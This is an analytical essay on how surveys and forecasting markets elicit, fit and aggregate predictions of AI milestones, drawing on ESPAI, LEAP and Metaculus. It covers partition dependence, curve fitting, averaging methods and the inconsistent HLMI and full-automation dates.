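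The second experiment gave traders more time to look things up than a short laboratory session does. Over several weeks in 2006, 456 people traded on the number of games that basketball teams would win in the NBA playoffs and the number of goals that football teams would score in the World Cup. One group could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4–7 games or 8–11 games, while the other had a single range of 4–11. The researchers also asked participants for their own probabilities. The median gap between the split and merged ranges was 20 points for the NBA and 15 for the World Cup. The effect persisted despite several weeks of news about the teams.

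These two experiments are the best evidence that ranges change forecasts, because the researchers varied the ranges but kept the event the same. The other two datasets are useful because they come from people betting in markets that nobody had set up for research.

The third dataset came from 153 markets on economic statistics run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs. Their prices predicted the statistics adequately but were too close to equal across the ranges on offer. Nobody ran the same market twice with different ranges, so something other than partition dependence could have caused this. The results still suggest that experience and large stakes don't reliably eliminate the bias.

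The fourth came from horse races between 1992 and 2001, with 6.3 million starts. Bettors are known to overrate long shots, and partition dependence predicts that they do so more in smaller fields. For a horse with a 5% chance of winning, an equal split would give 20% in a field of five and 9% in a field of eleven. The data showed this pattern. A general fondness for long shots wouldn't predict it, though other differences between small and large races might.

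Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialised theory could explain any one of the four results, but argue that no alternative explains them all. They seem right that the effect exists. Its size is less certain, and only the two experiments measure it directly.

All of this evidence comes from subjects other than AI, so the size of the effect on AI dates could be quite different. It could be larger, because people get regular feedback on weather forecasts and sports results but not on milestones such as HLMI. It could also be smaller, because someone with a firm view about AI may pay little attention to the number of bins.

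Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur* shows how much the listed dates could affect the answer. The question is when most researchers will agree that a superintelligent, fairly general AI exists. Each year from 2023 to 2040 had its own answer, but all later years shared one. At one point the 18 single years had a combined price of about 51%, "Some year after 2040" was at 32%, and an answer for "never" was at 4%.

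Traders clearly didn't split probability equally over those 20 answers, but if the number of answers influenced them at all, it pushed probability towards the years up to 2040. An equal split would put 90% on those years and 5% on the years after 2040. Grouping the single years into six three-year bins would have left eight answers, and an equal split would then have put 12.5% on "after 2040". The prices can't show how much this would have mattered, because traders saw only one version.

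### Deadlines that barely matter

Cumulative questions have a related problem, even though they don't list bins. In the book *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment from early 2012 in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked one group of forecasters whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months, and another group whether it would fall within six. They did the same with superforecasters, the top performers in a series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes how the organisers selected them each year and put them in elite teams.

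| Group | Within three months | Within six months | Implied hazard for months four to six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 11% |

Both rows are coherent, since the probability rises with the deadline in each. The first row still has a problem, which the last column shows by applying the hazard formula to the book's figures. The ordinary forecasters' answers imply a 40% chance that the government would fall in the first three months, but only a 2% chance that it would fall in the next three if it survived. With a constant hazard, 40% at three months would become 64% at six. For the superforecasters, 15% would become 28%, which is close to the 24% they gave.

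The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that forecasters would neglect the deadline. On his account, people replace a hard question (how likely is this within three months?) with an easier one (how strong are the arguments that it will happen?). The arguments about Assad's army and allies were the same for both deadlines, so the answers were too. Kahneman did not expect the superforecasters to do so well. Each of them had seen only one deadline, so they must have considered the length of time without a second deadline to compare it with.

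The Syrian question was an extreme case. In the other examples Mellers and colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer deadlines, but the increase was too small. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the superforecasters' lower probabilities turned out better for both deadlines, though one event is weak evidence of anyone's accuracy.

Partition dependence could add to the problem. A question with one deadline has two possible answers, and an equal split gives each 50% whether the deadline is next month or next century. Someone who believed the superforecasters' 15% and 24%, but gave half the weight to an equal split, would answer 32.5% and 37%. This would shrink the gap from 9 points to 4.5, which is still larger than the ordinary forecasters' 1-point gap, so neglect of the deadline probably contributed too.

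This matters for AI forecasts when different people are asked about different deadlines. Suppose one poll finds a 40% chance of a milestone by 2030 and another finds 41% by 2035. A reader might conclude that the milestone is unlikely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, when the respondents may have ignored the date.

ESPAI's fixed-years framing shows each respondent three horizons at once, which makes the length of time hard to overlook, but the listed horizons can still influence the answers. Three horizons divide the future into four periods, and someone who split probability equally among those periods would answer 25%, 50% and 75% whatever years the survey listed. That person would give "within 10 years" 25% if it were the first horizon on the list and 75% if it were the last. If respondents' answers were pulled substantially toward an equal split, this could explain part of the jump in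 10-year probabilities after Zhang and colleagues switched to nearer horizons in 2019.

HLMI is a strong counterexample. In 2019, the recontacted researchers' median probability for the first horizon was only 1%. An equal split would have contributed a quarter of its weight to that answer, so its weight could have been at most 4%. The number of horizons may matter more for questions where respondents have no firm opinion.

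### Asking for the whole histogram

In some interfaces, respondents fill in every bin at once. In the SPIES method (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), a respondent sees the full range of possible outcomes divided into intervals and gives each one a probability. In the "chips and bins" method, respondents use counters instead of numbers. They might get 20 chips, each worth 5%, and stack them in columns until the shape looks right. For AI dates, the columns would be periods of years, with one for "later or never".

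If respondents must allocate exactly 100%, or all of their chips, the result is automatically coherent. But SPIES was developed mainly to reduce overprecision, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2023; first published in 2010) compared ranges that people stated directly with ranges calculated from their histograms. The calculated ranges were significantly less overprecise. One plausible reason is that people have to consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored.

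Partition dependence is another possible reason. Suppose someone is certain that an event will fall in one particular bin out of ten, but their answer gives half its weight to an equal split across the bins. They will report 55% for their favourite bin and 5% for each of the others. The histogram is now wider, and a range calculated from it will contain the true answer more often, even though the person has learned nothing. Partition dependence would be offsetting overconfidence. This may improve accuracy, but the amount of correction depends on how many bins the designer provides and how far they extend.

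Later evidence is less favourable to the idea that drawing a histogram makes people more cautious. Hu and Simmons (2023) asked people to make predictions and then measured their confidence in them. Building a full distribution first usually made people more overconfident, contrary to what the researchers expected. The two results can both be true, since a histogram may give a better range than the one a person would have stated, while drawing it makes that person surer of the outcome they think most likely.

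Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay Understanding of Probability Distributions*, tested an interface much like chips and bins. They showed people a rapid series of numbers and then asked about the distribution behind them. Averages and ranges calculated from the histograms people built were more accurate than those they stated directly. The researchers knew the right answer, and participants had just seen a large sample from the distribution. Forecasters of AI milestones have no such sample. The experiment therefore shows that people can report a distribution they have learned, but it doesn't test whether forecasters have a good one to report.

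Researchers can measure how much a histogram's bins influence the answers by giving different versions to randomly chosen halves of a survey's respondents. In the example at the start, the two versions gave 27.5% and 40% for "after 2040 or never". Dividing that 12.5-point difference by the 25-point difference in the equal splits gives a weight of 0.5, and solving the formula for the belief recovers the original 30%. Real respondents won't all follow the formula, and the correction can overshoot. Applied to the Münster temperatures, it turns prices of 85% and 70.7% into a 99% chance of more than 20°C, more certainty than either group of traders showed.

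## How do surveys turn a few answers into a full distribution?

An expert who answers three questions about a milestone gives three points on a CDF. Researchers have to fill in the rest of the curve to get a probability for any other year or to combine answers given under different framings.

ESPAI's organisers fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma CDF, to each person's three answers and then averaged everyone's curves, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Respondents only typed in numbers and never saw the curves.

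### Fitting a curve to three answers

Both framings produce the same kind of data, three pairs of a year and a probability. "50% within 20 years" is the pair (20, 50%), whichever of the two numbers the respondent supplied. The formula for the gamma CDF is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Here t is the number of years after the survey, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape k controls how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1 the hazard is constant, and if k is above 1 it starts at zero and climbs towards 1/θ. The fitting program searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve's.

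Take an invented respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. (The median answers in the 2023 survey were similar, at 5, 20 and 50 years.) The best fit has k ≈ 1.36 and θ ≈ 19.7 years:

| Years from survey | Respondent's answer | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 11% |
| 20 | 50% | 49% |
| 60 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | not asked | 99% |

The curve misses all three answers by about a percentage point. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two answers exactly, but it would then match the third only by chance. A gamma curve that matched the first two answers would reach 90% about seven years too early.

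### What the curve adds

The errors in this example are small. The fitted curve also makes claims that the respondent never made, and these can matter more.

A gamma curve is smooth and has at most one peak in its yearly probabilities. It can't represent the belief that current methods will either succeed by 2030 or fail, in which case nothing will happen for decades. Its cumulative probability also always rises to 100%, so it leaves no probability for "never".

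The part of the curve after the last answer, its tail, comes entirely from the formula. The invented respondent left a 10% chance for everything after year 60. They might believe that HLMI is probably impossible if it hasn't arrived by then, and put most of that 10% on "never". The fitted curve instead gives HLMI about a 5% chance of arriving in each later year if it hasn't arrived already, which leaves only 1.3% for everything after year 100. A different standard curve, the lognormal, would leave 3% after year 100 if it passed through the respondent's 50% and 90% answers, and nothing the respondent said favours one figure over the other.

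Some answers hardly constrain the curve. If someone gives a 0% chance that a milestone will be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years, any gamma curve that stays near zero for 40 years fits almost perfectly, whether it reaches 50% in a century or in a million years.

The 2023 analysis recorded "never" as 100 million years, but fitting a gamma curve can still remove a respondent's doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 50 years, and "never" for 90%. The best-fitting curve passes through the first two points and reaches 100% long before year 100 million, so it misses the third answer by ten percentage points. In 2022 the organisers had replaced "never" with the largest number of years that any other respondent gave. Grace and colleagues found that the exact size of the replacement made no difference to the 2023 results, as this example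 would predict.

### Which answers reach the average

The organisers deleted contradictory answers instead of repairing them. The 555 sets of answers in which the probability fell over time came from about 200 people, some of whom had probably misread the question. Someone who answered 50%, 30% and 20% for 10, 20 and 40 years may have thought the question asked them to divide 100% among three periods.

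To remove answers with this mistake, Grace and colleagues deleted another 117 sets of answers that added up to 100%, all from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere in the survey. This check would miss a person who always answered 20%, 30% and 50%. Their last answer would be counted as a 50% chance within 40 years, when they may have meant 100%.

Deletion avoids guessing which number was wrong. It also removes people whose views might differ from everyone else's, but they gave only about 3% of answers, so they could hardly have changed the result. Incomplete answers led to slightly more deletions (568 sets). Where the meaning was clear, the organisers corrected the answer, for example by changing "2033" to 10 when the answer should have been a number of years.

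### The combined forecast for HLMI

The organisers combine the fitted curves by averaging the curves' probabilities for each future year. They include curves from both framings in the same average.

For HLMI, the 1,714 responses from October 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2022 survey, with 461 responses, had given 2029 and 2060. Inviting authors from four more venues in 2023 doesn't explain the 13-year shift in the 50% date, since respondents from the two original venues gave almost exactly the same date as the others.

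The median gives little indication of how wide this distribution is. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, the same method gives a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. The year 2110 is 87 years after the survey, but the fixed-years group answered questions about HLMI only up to 40 years ahead, so its contribution to the 80% date comes entirely from the tails of fitted curves.

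### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

ESPAI averages respondents' probabilities for each year. It could instead average the years at which respondents reach each probability, which can give very different results.

Suppose one expert thinks an event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 10 years, and another thinks the same about the next 50. For the first 10 years, the average of their two CDFs is

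F(t) = ½ (t/10 + t/50) = 0.06t

which reaches 50% at 8.3 years. The experts' own medians are 5 and 25 years, and the average of those is 15.

| Probability | First expert | Second expert | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 5 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 25 years | 8.3 years | 15 years |
| 90% | 9 years | 45 years | 40 years | 27 years |

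Averaging probabilities gives the forecast of someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. Most of the probability on early dates comes from the first expert, who is certain the event will happen within 10 years, and all of the probability on late dates comes from the second. Averaging dates gives a compromise forecast in which the event is equally likely at any time in the next 30 years. Neither expert believes that, but it could be reasonable if both were making noisy estimates of the same thing.

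Averaging dates fails when a few people give enormous numbers. Adamczewski reports that the mean 90% date for HLMI was 457,000 years away, although the median was 50 years. Four answers of "never", each recorded as 100 million years, would be enough to produce a mean that large among the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities group.

Taking the median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve whether one uses the median probability for each year or the median date for each probability. If a third expert thinks the event is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years, that expert's curve lies between the other two everywhere. It is therefore the median curve, and it reaches 50% at 10 years.

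Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging probabilities (for two forecasts, the square root of the product of their odds). It responds much more to extreme forecasts than the ordinary average does. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%. This is an advantage only if the second expert has good reasons for being so sure. Adamczewski couldn't apply the method to ESPAI without first trimming the data, because for nearly every year some fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single 0% or 100% can determine the whole average.

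### How much do these choices matter?

Adamczewski refitted the 2023 data in several ways to test how much the gamma curve distorts the results. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. When the curve couldn't pass through all three points, it tended to match two closely and miss the 10% or 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

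Adamczewski blames the use of squared error for this. A miss of ten percentage points costs the same anywhere on the scale, even though 50% and 60% are similar beliefs, while 90% and 99.98% are very different ones. An alternative is log loss, which for each answer p and fitted probability q is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Even a perfect fit has some loss under this formula, so the penalty for a miss is the loss above that minimum. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.53 when the fitted curve gives 99.98% where the answer was 90%, but only 0.02 when it gives 60% where the answer was 50%. Refitting with log loss removed the worst mismatches. Adamczewski also tried other standard curves, and flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

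None of these changes affected the average much. This is probably partly because most of the original fits were good enough, though Adamczewski does not fully understand why the bad ones matter so little. The gamma curve can badly misrepresent an individual's forecast, but it is not why ESPAI's combined forecast looks the way it does.

Replacing the mean with the median made a much larger difference. For every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later crosses above it, so it gives a narrower range of dates. The median starts lower because a minority of high answers raises the mean. In the fixed-years group's raw HLMI answers, for example, the median chance within 10 years was 10%, while the mean was 18%. For distant dates, most people are nearly certain that the milestone will have been reached, and a few sceptics pull the mean below the median.

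Adamczewski prefers the median to the mean but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. That low confidence seems right, because the median shows what a typical expert thinks and ignores how extreme the minority is, while the mean allows for the possibility that the minority is right. Readers who see only "50% by 2047" can't tell which method produced it.

### Uncertainty within a person and disagreement between people

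A wide combined distribution can mean that each expert is unsure, or that the experts are individually confident and disagree. The HLMI answers suggest a lot of disagreement. In the fixed-years group, the middle 70% of answers for the chance of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%. ESPAI's published confidence band is much narrower because it covers only sampling error. When Adamczewski plotted the range containing 95% of individual curves, it covered almost the entire chart.

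Statisticians can separate the two sources with the law of total variance. For a distribution made by averaging people's probabilities,

total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of people's mean dates

The expert who expects the event within 10 years has a variance of 8.3 squared years, and the one who allows 50 years has a variance of 208.3. The average, 108.3, measures the uncertainty within experts. Their mean dates are 5 and 25 years away, and the variance of those means, 100, measures the disagreement between them. So uncertainty within experts makes up 52% of the total variance, and disagreement makes up 48%. Averaging their dates instead would give a variance of only 75, which is less than the uncertainty within experts alone.

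### How LEAP asks and pools

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP and reports the panel's makeup in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

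LEAP asks the same people five or six forecasting questions roughly every month, so it can track changes of opinion without having to account for a changing sample. It pays experts about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while the ESPAI organisers estimated that their much broader survey took 16 minutes.

Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of top AI labs were under-represented, making up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed.

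LEAP uses both of ESPAI's framings. For some questions, respondents give the probability of an event by each of several dates, and for others they give quantiles, usually 25%, 50% and 75%, of either a date or a quantity in a given year. They see background information and past data, and can drag points on a chart or type in numbers. The software is designed to reject quantiles in the wrong order, but a few get through when people edit their answers later, and the organisers delete those. These deletions and corrections of impossible values together affect less than 1% of forecasts. Catching a contradiction while the respondent is still there is better than deleting it later, because the respondent can decide which number to change.

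Murphy and colleagues pool the quantile answers as ESPAI does, by fitting a curve to each person's three numbers and averaging the curves. They use a gamma curve if the outcome is limited on one side only, such as a date that could be arbitrarily late, and a beta curve if it is limited on both sides, such as a percentage.

LEAP minimises errors in the units of the outcome, which for dates are years, instead of errors in probability. For the respondent who answered 5, 20 and 60 years, this method would put the 90% date at almost exactly 60 years, compared with 57 under ESPAI's, but the 10% date would fall to just over 4 years. An error of one year counts equally at either end, so the fit favours the late dates, where errors in years tend to be larger.

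The tails need even more guesswork than in ESPAI, because half of each person's probability lies below the 25% quantile or above the 75% quantile. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable there. They also cite research showing that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way gives a badly calibrated result, so the pooled distribution is better as a description of what experts believe than as a forecast.

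Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. A panel member who was as uncertain as a typical colleague, but ignored the disagreement, would miss about half of the variance.

The split between each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters can change with the time horizon. In forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, forecasters' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 but 53% for 2030, so disagreement accounted for a larger share at the longer horizon. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%, and the middle half of experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The middle half of the pooled distribution, which also includes each expert's own uncertainty, ran from 7% to 35%.

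### What the experts disagree about

Surveys can break disagreement down further by asking about separate scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and other groups how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, then asked for economic forecasts under each scenario.

This design can separate disagreements that otherwise look alike. Suppose two economists both give rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it. If one expects 8% growth under rapid progress and the other expects 3%, their overall forecasts are 3.2% and 2.2%, and they disagree only about AI's effects on growth. If both expected 8% but the second gave rapid progress a 5% chance, their forecasts would be 3.2% and 2.3%, and they would disagree only about how likely rapid progress is.

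Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they held different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they expected different rates of AI progress. Their decomposition covers only disagreement between people, so it can't be compared directly with LEAP's 49% and 51%. It shows that experts with similar AI timelines may still expect very different economies.

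### LEAP's timelines for AGI

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

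The question had two parts. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that AGI exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does. This split lets panellists who think it may never happen express that doubt in the first part and still give a date for every quantile in the second.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

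The institute's summary gives the experts' median as 2050, but that date depends on agreement happening this century. Multiplying by 80% removes the condition:

| Date | If agreement comes before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The probability in the right-hand column reaches 50% in about 2057, if it rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because the medians for the two parts may come from different people. The seven-year difference is still large enough to matter when comparing this forecast with one that has no such condition.

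Each end of the range from 2039 to 2065 is a median of individual answers, so the range describes a typical expert's uncertainty and doesn't show how much the experts disagree. If disagreement accounted for half of the variance here, as it did on average in the first three surveys, the pooled distribution's standard deviation would be about 1.4 times a typical expert's.

LEAP's 2050 also isn't comparable with ESPAI's 2047, even apart from the different milestones and survey dates, because the surveys combine answers differently. LEAP's headline dates are medians of respondents' quantiles, while ESPAI's come from averaging respondents' probabilities. The two methods can give different dates from the same data.

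The eighth survey also covered a nearer milestone, based on software tasks that the AI evaluator METR rates by how long they take a human expert. Panellists forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Their median forecasts for the task length AI would reach at that success rate by the end of 2026 were 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours respectively, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's year-end median.

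## Do forecasts of related milestones fit together?

Because a stricter milestone can't be more likely than a looser one by any date, its median can't come first either.

Answers to ESPAI's two broadest questions seem to break this rule by decades. In 2023, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

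### Every task and every occupation

The first date is for HLMI and the second is for full automation of labor (FAOL). ESPAI defined FAOL as the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. Under both definitions, respondents were to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

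Different people answered the two questions. As AI Impacts' FAQ on its survey methods explains, the organisers send most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that they can ask more of them. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Grace and colleagues report these combined forecasts:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap between 50% dates |
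|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. FAOL must then arrive no later than HLMI, and it could arrive earlier because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. The researchers who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore have given FAOL at least 50% by then.

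ESPAI's averaging can't explain the reversal, because if everyone's FAOL curve were at or above their HLMI curve, the average curves would be in that order too. The size of the gap is less certain, since the 2116 date depends partly on the tails of fitted curves. The 10% dates don't depend on those tails, and they are also in the wrong order, by 10 to 21 years.

### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They reason that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the difference must be a framing effect. In their 2024 preprint, they also described the relationship between tasks and occupations as "debatable".

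The respondents' answers are defensible if they thought of a task as short and well specified. A job also involves deciding what needs doing, switching between activities and dealing with surprises, so they could expect machines to do every task long before machines could replace a surgeon. The questions' wording doesn't support this reading very well, though, because the FAOL definition refers to an occupation as a "task" and requires only that suitable machines *could* be built.

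AI Impacts tested its questions by having people talk through their answers aloud. Based on those tests, the preprint suggests that some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have assumed that FAOL required employers to adopt the machines. The first suggestion fits poorly with another survey result. When FAOL respondents named a job that would be among the last automated, the largest category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77). The second suggestion is harder to rule out, since waiting for adoption could easily add decades.

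The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL question didn't. FAOL respondents could therefore allow for a war or an economic collapse, but this could explain the whole gap only if they thought the chance of such a disruption within 14 years was at least 50%. Adamczewski's reanalysis gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, so its chance by 2037 is at least that high. If *s* is the chance of avoiding a disruption until 2037, FAOL should have at least a 0.2 × *s* chance by then. The survey gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, so *s* can be at most 50%.

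The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for a job they had themselves named as one that would be automated late. Anyone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. The HLMI question did not follow questions about such hard cases.

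Forecasts for individual tasks suggest that HLMI respondents overlooked hard cases. In the preprint, the 50% date for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, but the date for HLMI, which includes that task, was 24 years away. The dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were also later than HLMI's. A three-year difference between separate groups of respondents could be chance, but a coherent HLMI date should be well after the date for any one hard task, because HLMI requires every task. If two unrelated tasks each have a 50% chance of being achieved by 2050, the chance of both is only 25%. FAOL's date, by contrast, was later than the dates for all four listed occupations, as it should be.

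This makes question order the best-supported explanation, though differences in interpretation probably contributed. AI Impacts could test the effect of question order by asking some respondents about FAOL without the list and others about HLMI after a list of difficult tasks.

Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives a more pessimistic explanation. He compares the result to a 2010 poll in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". He thinks most respondents understood the words but had no settled opinion, so they formed one on the spot, influenced by the wording. If he is right, neither 2047 nor 2116 is a considered forecast. Discussing the survey's limitations, Grace and colleagues similarly write that large framing effects suggest "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide".

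A survey that asked only one of the questions would not have shown that the other produces such a different date, even though a distinction between tasks and occupations is easy to find after seeing the results. This matters because people often quote only one of the dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, for example, cited 2116 as evidence that AI experts are far more conservative than company executives, without mentioning 2047.

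The same survey contains a third, indirect estimate. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they worked in it. Extending that progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years until an area reaches human level, closer to HLMI's 24 years than to FAOL's 93. That isn't strong support for the HLMI date, since the median area should reach human level before the last one does.

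### The Metaculus gap question

Metaculus, a forecasting site where users submit probability distributions and earn points for accuracy, has separate questions for the arrival of "weakly general" and "general" AI. At one point their medians were 14 April 2026 and 26 January 2031, about 57 months apart. A third question asked directly about the time from weak AGI to a more advanced system, and its median was about 26 months. The apparent contradiction between these forecasts is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

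In the comments on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one reader was puzzled that the two dates were 11 years apart when the gap question gave about 10 months. Another replied that people had already pointed out this inconsistency at least twice. In 2026, Metaculus listed median dates of 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, which are 38 months apart, but a median gap of 28 months.

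These numbers can all come from a perfectly coherent forecaster, because the difference between two medians doesn't have to equal the median difference. Suppose someone considers three cases equally likely:

| Case | Years until weak AI | Years until general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Second | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| **Median** | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| **Mean** | 5 | 9.3 | 4.3 |

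The medians are 5 years apart, but the median gap is 1 year. The median of 5 comes from the second case and the median of 10 from the third, so subtracting them gives a gap that doesn't occur in any of the cases. The same thing happens if the rows are three forecasters who are each certain of their own dates. The difference between the means does equal the mean gap, since 9.3 − 5 = 4.3.

The difference between the median dates for weak and general AI can differ from the median gap between them even when the length of the gap is independent of when weak AI arrives. Suppose weak AI is equally likely to arrive in 0, 4 or 8 years, and general AI is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 20 years later. The median is 4 years for weak AI and 9 years for general AI, a difference of 5 years, but the median gap is 2 years. The one-in-three chance of a 20-year gap pushes the median dates further apart without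 raising the median gap.

Metaculus forecasters saw some chance of a very long gap. In a 2025 copy of Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the median was 29.9 months, but 12.1% of the probability was on more than 600 months. That 12.1% alone adds at least 72 months to the mean, so the mean is more than twice the median.

The quartiles allow a better test. In 2026, forecasters gave weak AI a 25% chance of arriving after 1 November 2029, and the gap a 25% chance of exceeding 117 months. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most 50%, so there is at least a 50% chance that neither does, in which case the gap ends by August 2039. The median end date therefore can't be after August 2039, and the same reasoning with the lower quartiles shows that it can't be before June 2027. Any median between those dates is compatible with the quartiles,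 and November 2030 is well inside the range.

### Were the milestones the same?

That test assumes that the gap ends when general AI arrives, but the gap question asks about "superintelligent AI", which Alexander describes as AI that can beat humans at everything. Under Metaculus's (2023) definition, weakly general AI has to pass a fairly easy Turing test and complete other tasks that a typical college-educated person could. General AI has to answer expert-level questions, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set, according to Alexander. It also has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the Metaculus question.

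A harder end point should make the gap longer, which makes the short median gap more puzzling. Another difference has the opposite effect. The date questions require someone to test a system and announce the result, while the gap question asks when an AI is created. Alexander quotes a leading Metaculus forecaster who was less worried about whether an AI could pass all the tests than about whether anyone would run them. A long delay in testing would postpone the official date of general AI without changing when anyone built a superintelligent system.

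The questions also drew different groups of forecasters. In 2026 the two date questions had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, while the gap question had 357. The published medians therefore don't show that any individual, or even the group as a whole, held contradictory beliefs.

Another pair of Metaculus questions allows a stricter comparison. In late 2025, the page for the gap question also listed a question about the time from weak AGI to a "superintelligent oracle", a system that answers questions. If any superintelligent AI could also serve as an oracle, an oracle can't arrive later than superintelligent AI, so none of its quartiles should be later either. The lower quartile and median met this condition, at 5 and 22 months for the oracle and 9 and 33 for superintelligent AI. But the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle and 135 for superintelligent AI. The forecasts contradict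 each other if the definitions are nested this way, though again the two groups of forecasters were different.

### How to test coherence across milestones

A good test would ask the same people about both milestones, which LEAP could easily do with its regular panel. Half the panel could be asked about HLMI first and the other half about FAOL first, to show whether the order matters. Comparing the two halves' first answers would repeat ESPAI's comparison between groups, and their second answers would show whether people keep the gap between the milestones after seeing both questions.

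The definitions would also need to refer to each other. The FAOL question could define an occupation as the set of tasks its workers perform, and both questions could make the same assumption about scientific disruption. For milestones like Metaculus's, the gap question would have to cover the time between the exact events in the two date questions.

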